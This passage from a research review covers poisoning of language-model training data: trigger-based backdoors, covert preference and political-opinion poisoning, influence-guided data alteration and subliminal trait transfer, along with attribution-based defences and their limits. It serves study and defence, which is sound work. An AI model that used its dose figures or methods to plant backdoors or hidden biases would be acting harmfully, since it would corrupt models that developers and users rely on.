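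The same was true of fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The influence formula suggests that changing a model's opinion differs from installing any of these backdoors. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so they hardly constrain what a model does after it, however many are added. But a web corpus contains many arguments for and against abortion, and all of them affect the same stance. In the ten-answer example, two "oppose" answers out of ten gave that answer a probability of 0.2, while two out of a hundred would give it only 0.02. On this reasoning, an attacker who wants to change a stance should need a share of the relevant text rather than a fixed number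 of documents.

Souly and colleagues did not test this, and Anthropic's summary of the study leaves open whether more complex behaviours follow the same pattern. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Citroën over Renault

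Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something closer to opinions. They trained models to prefer Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus, or Pfizer's vaccine to Moderna's. The poisoned data made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They measured the preference by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to each of 20 new statements per pair than to the same statement with the names swapped.

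The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the attacker's favourite 52.5% of the time without poison. With poison, it did so 63.7% of the time at the lowest dose, 71.2% at the middle dose and 71.5% at the highest.

Graf and colleagues report doses as shares of the training data, but the number of poisoned tokens explains their results better. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share contains far more poisoned tokens for a larger model. The table lists the increases in preference, in percentage points, by the approximate number of poisoned tokens.

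| Poisoned tokens | 65-million-parameter model | 709-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | +3.0 | not tested |
| 260,000 to 280,000 | +9.5 | +11.1 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | +18.6 | +17.6 |
| 28 million | not tested | +20.7 |

In the two middle rows, the poisoned share is ten times higher for the small model, yet the effects are nearly the same. A preference can therefore behave like a backdoor, at least when the rest of the corpus contains little about it. Ordinary web text seldom compares Citroën with Renault. A question on which millions of documents already contain opinions would be a harder test.

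Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept only 2.6 of 19.0. With 20 statements per pair, an effect of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT can override a stance from pretraining, although the tuning data here were general chat and safety examples.

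### Fifty instructions about Joe Biden

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data has less need to worry about later tuning. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with answers. The slant was mild. One answer credits Biden with two diplomatic initiatives, then adds that critics think they "may be more about optics than effective change".

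After training on this data, Llama 3.1 8B gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion than a model trained on clean data. The test had only ten questions per subject, so if these figures are percentage points, they amount to four and six answers. Some questions were also about public opinion rather than the model's own, such as how people generally view Biden's economic policy. A model could have answered that question more negatively because it had learned that Biden is unpopular, without becoming more critical of him itself.

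Fifty examples are about 5% of such a small data set, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used a similar number, 50 to 200, to change GPT-4.1's political answers. Neither experiment varied the amount of clean data, so they can't show whether 50 examples would still be enough in a set of 100,000.

### Altering documents that are already there

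An attacker could also use influence functions to decide which existing examples to alter. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classifiers and small language models. For the classifiers, it used EK-FAC to choose 100 of 45,000 training images, then changed those images slightly so that the model would favour a chosen label for a test image, such as "ship" for a photograph of a car.

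The probability of the chosen label rose in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. The model made that label its first choice in 37% of trials, up from 10%. (The starting figure is 10% because the researchers tried all ten labels on each image, and the model already gave it one of them.)

The method was much weaker in a language model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. Rosser and colleagues tried to make the model predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". The probability of the target animal usually rose more than that of other animals, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

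Text is harder to alter gradually than an image, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a word can only be replaced by another word. The altered stories contained phrases such as "Once upon a stern there one", which any reader would notice. The influence estimates were also less accurate for the language model. In the image experiments, the effect shrank when the researchers retrained for longer. They conclude that there is no good evidence such attacks would survive full pretraining or post-training.

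Rosser and colleagues found that the method works best for strengthening behaviour a model has already learned. On a simple cipher task, it raised the probability of a wrong answer, but not enough to overcome the model's confidence in the right one. Improbable answers were therefore harder to produce, just as absurd facts were harder to teach in Slocum and colleagues' work.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

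Someone who reads poisoned data can see when it argues for a position, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

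Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarize. One small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the student has parameters θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ includes the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some prompt with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

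ηJᵀJδ.

The inner product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. The argument holds only if both models start from the same parameters, since otherwise δ isn't the difference between them. It also covers only the parameters, so it doesn't guarantee that a given trait will appear in the student's answers.

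People can't catch this by reading the data, because a list of numbers contains nothing about owls. A filter for harmful text has the same problem. Liu and colleagues' student models drifted slightly towards their teachers' survey answers after training on school arithmetic, which may be a weak case of the same effect.

Other hidden influences leave more evidence. In phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answers ordinary requests, and researchers remove every answer that mentions it. A student model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, but Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of it that people and language models can often spot.

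### When the trait passes on

Subliminal learning depends heavily on how developers train the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters and appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use in each part of the network.

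The effect also depended on the surrounding prompt. In one setting, a model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals before training, and in 50% after training with its usual system prompt. When Nief and colleagues removed that prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in only 13% of its answers.

Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA itself is the cause. In their experiments with 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that loved cats, a student named the cat 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time with a rank-1 correction. But the trait also appeared under full training with much more data, and in high-rank corrections with a penalty on large parameter changes. They suspect that any limit on the size or complexity of the update pushes the student toward the simplest change that fits the numbers, which is to adopt the teacher's preference.

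Developers often use such constraints to limit unwanted side effects. But in a related experiment with preference pairs, raising DPO's β, which holds a model closer to its reference, strengthened the hidden bias. A setting that limits ordinary drift in a model's stances might therefore make the model easier to influence covertly.

There is little evidence so far that opinions transfer in this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that in the standard set-up, the statement "AI is superior to humans" did not transfer at all and only one of four models clearly picked up a simple preference, though a modified method worked better. Direct questions can also miss what did transfer. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories.

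### Which tokens carry it

One explanation for subliminal learning is token entanglement, the idea that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, which the teacher then writes more often. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that such a link can mean at least four things:

- the animal and the number become more probable together
- their output vectors point in similar directions
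- researchers can read the animal from the model's internal state
- that internal state controls the answer

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement contributed to subliminal transfer through number lists but was not its main carrier.

The evidence is stronger for divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. They make up about a tenth of the data, and leaving them out of the loss largely suppresses the effect. A divergence token isn't necessarily improbable, because the teachers may disagree where two numbers are almost equally likely. Ranking tokens by loss could miss many of them.

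### Searching for the source with influence scores

Influence scores don't depend on what a text appears to be about, so they might identify the responsible data when reading it doesn't. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this with three models and three animals per model. They scored single tokens and whole lists using EK-FAC and two versions of gradient cosine similarity, then trained students on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the data.

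EK-FAC worked best when it ranked individual tokens. For a Qwen model whose teacher had a preference for dogs, training on the top tenth of tokens produced as strong a preference as training on the full data set. The difference in preference between training on the top and bottom tenths was 0.25 to 1.30 times the full effect of subliminal training, depending on the model and animal. When EK-FAC ranked whole lists, this difference was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases, perhaps because a few important tokens were scattered over many lists.

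The cosine methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings, although one had worked almost as well as EK-FAC on bad career advice. In some runs, training on the tokens with the most negative EK-FAC scores instilled the preference about as well as training on those with the most positive scores, so a developer who removed only the top-ranked tokens would have left the negative ones in. Divergence tokens were usually a better guide than any influence score, but finding them requires extra teachers with other preferences.

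Attribution finds some openly slanted examples too. Panda and colleagues' method, f-INE, compares how strongly training batches push the model towards the behaviour with and without a given example, at 100 points during training. It then measures how easily the two sets of results can be told apart. An example that matters only occasionally can score high, even though averaging the results would hide its effect.

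On the instructions about Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained just over 60% of the poisoned examples, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method that averages gradient similarities. Deleting f-INE's top 20% from a set of about 1,050 examples would remove 210 examples, about 30 of them poisoned, and leave about 20 poisoned ones behind. Panda and colleagues measured how many of the poisoned examples ranked high, so we can't tell from this result whether the model's opinion would recover after the deletion.

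Other results are mixed. *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to trace abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples that caused it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for models that summarize documents. The defence treats the examples with the highest influence scores as suspects and passes them to a second filter that examines their meaning. Scoring took less than an hour on one graphics processor, but the models had only 400 million parameters.

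Even a good detector of poisoned pretraining data would mostly flag clean documents. Suppose a corpus has 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 2 million clean ones. That is too many to read, but the developer could delete them all and lose only about 1% of the corpus. The remaining 25 poisoned documents would be well below the 100 that failed to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An imperfect detector could therefore still prevent an attack, unless the attacker had added many more poisoned documents to make up for those deleted.

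### Knowing what to look for

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But the developer must choose a behaviour f before computing an influence score, and may not know which one to choose. To trace the gibberish backdoor, the developer would have to compute the gradient of the model's answers after the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger. Weckbecker and colleagues likewise had to supply the name of the teacher's favourite animal to use EK-FAC.

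Egan and colleagues propose a way to find an unknown trait that a teacher has passed on. They have the suspected teacher generate data for several tasks and train a separate copy of the base model on each task's data. A hidden trait should change every copy by a similar amount, while skills such as arithmetic should change some copies much more than others. Their estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one, where Δ̄ is the average parameter change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between copies.

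Suppose three copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill. The average change is 1 along the trait and 6 along the skill, so it points mostly along the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 10.7, and the two movements are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely along the trait.

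The researchers then amplify this direction and read the model's answers to see what has changed. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the amplified models mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers on unrelated subjects, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But the method always returns some direction, which could equally represent a harmless habit that all the teacher's answers share. It also needs a teacher that can generate new data on demand, so it wouldn't help with a poisoned web page. So far, the evidence covers only preferences for animals, not political or moral opinions.

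### Poisoning and open advocacy

Pro-Animal Wikipedians also write text that may change a model, and they don't ask its developer for permission. A definition of poisoning based on consent could, taken literally, cover them, along with anyone who publishes an essay hoping to influence future models. But they work openly and under Wikipedia's rules, so other editors can correct or remove what they write. The campaigns that Graf and colleagues consider would use automated accounts to post slanted comments that look like the views of ordinary readers.

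Influence scores can't distinguish an honest argument from a planted one, because both may push a model's parameters in the same direction. A developer who deleted every document that strongly affected a model's stance on animal welfare would remove the sourced edits along with the fake comments, and would be taking a side. Checking where text comes from avoids some of this problem. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering readers' comments separately from the main text of a page, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Those rules apply equally to every opinion, though they would discard many sincere comments.
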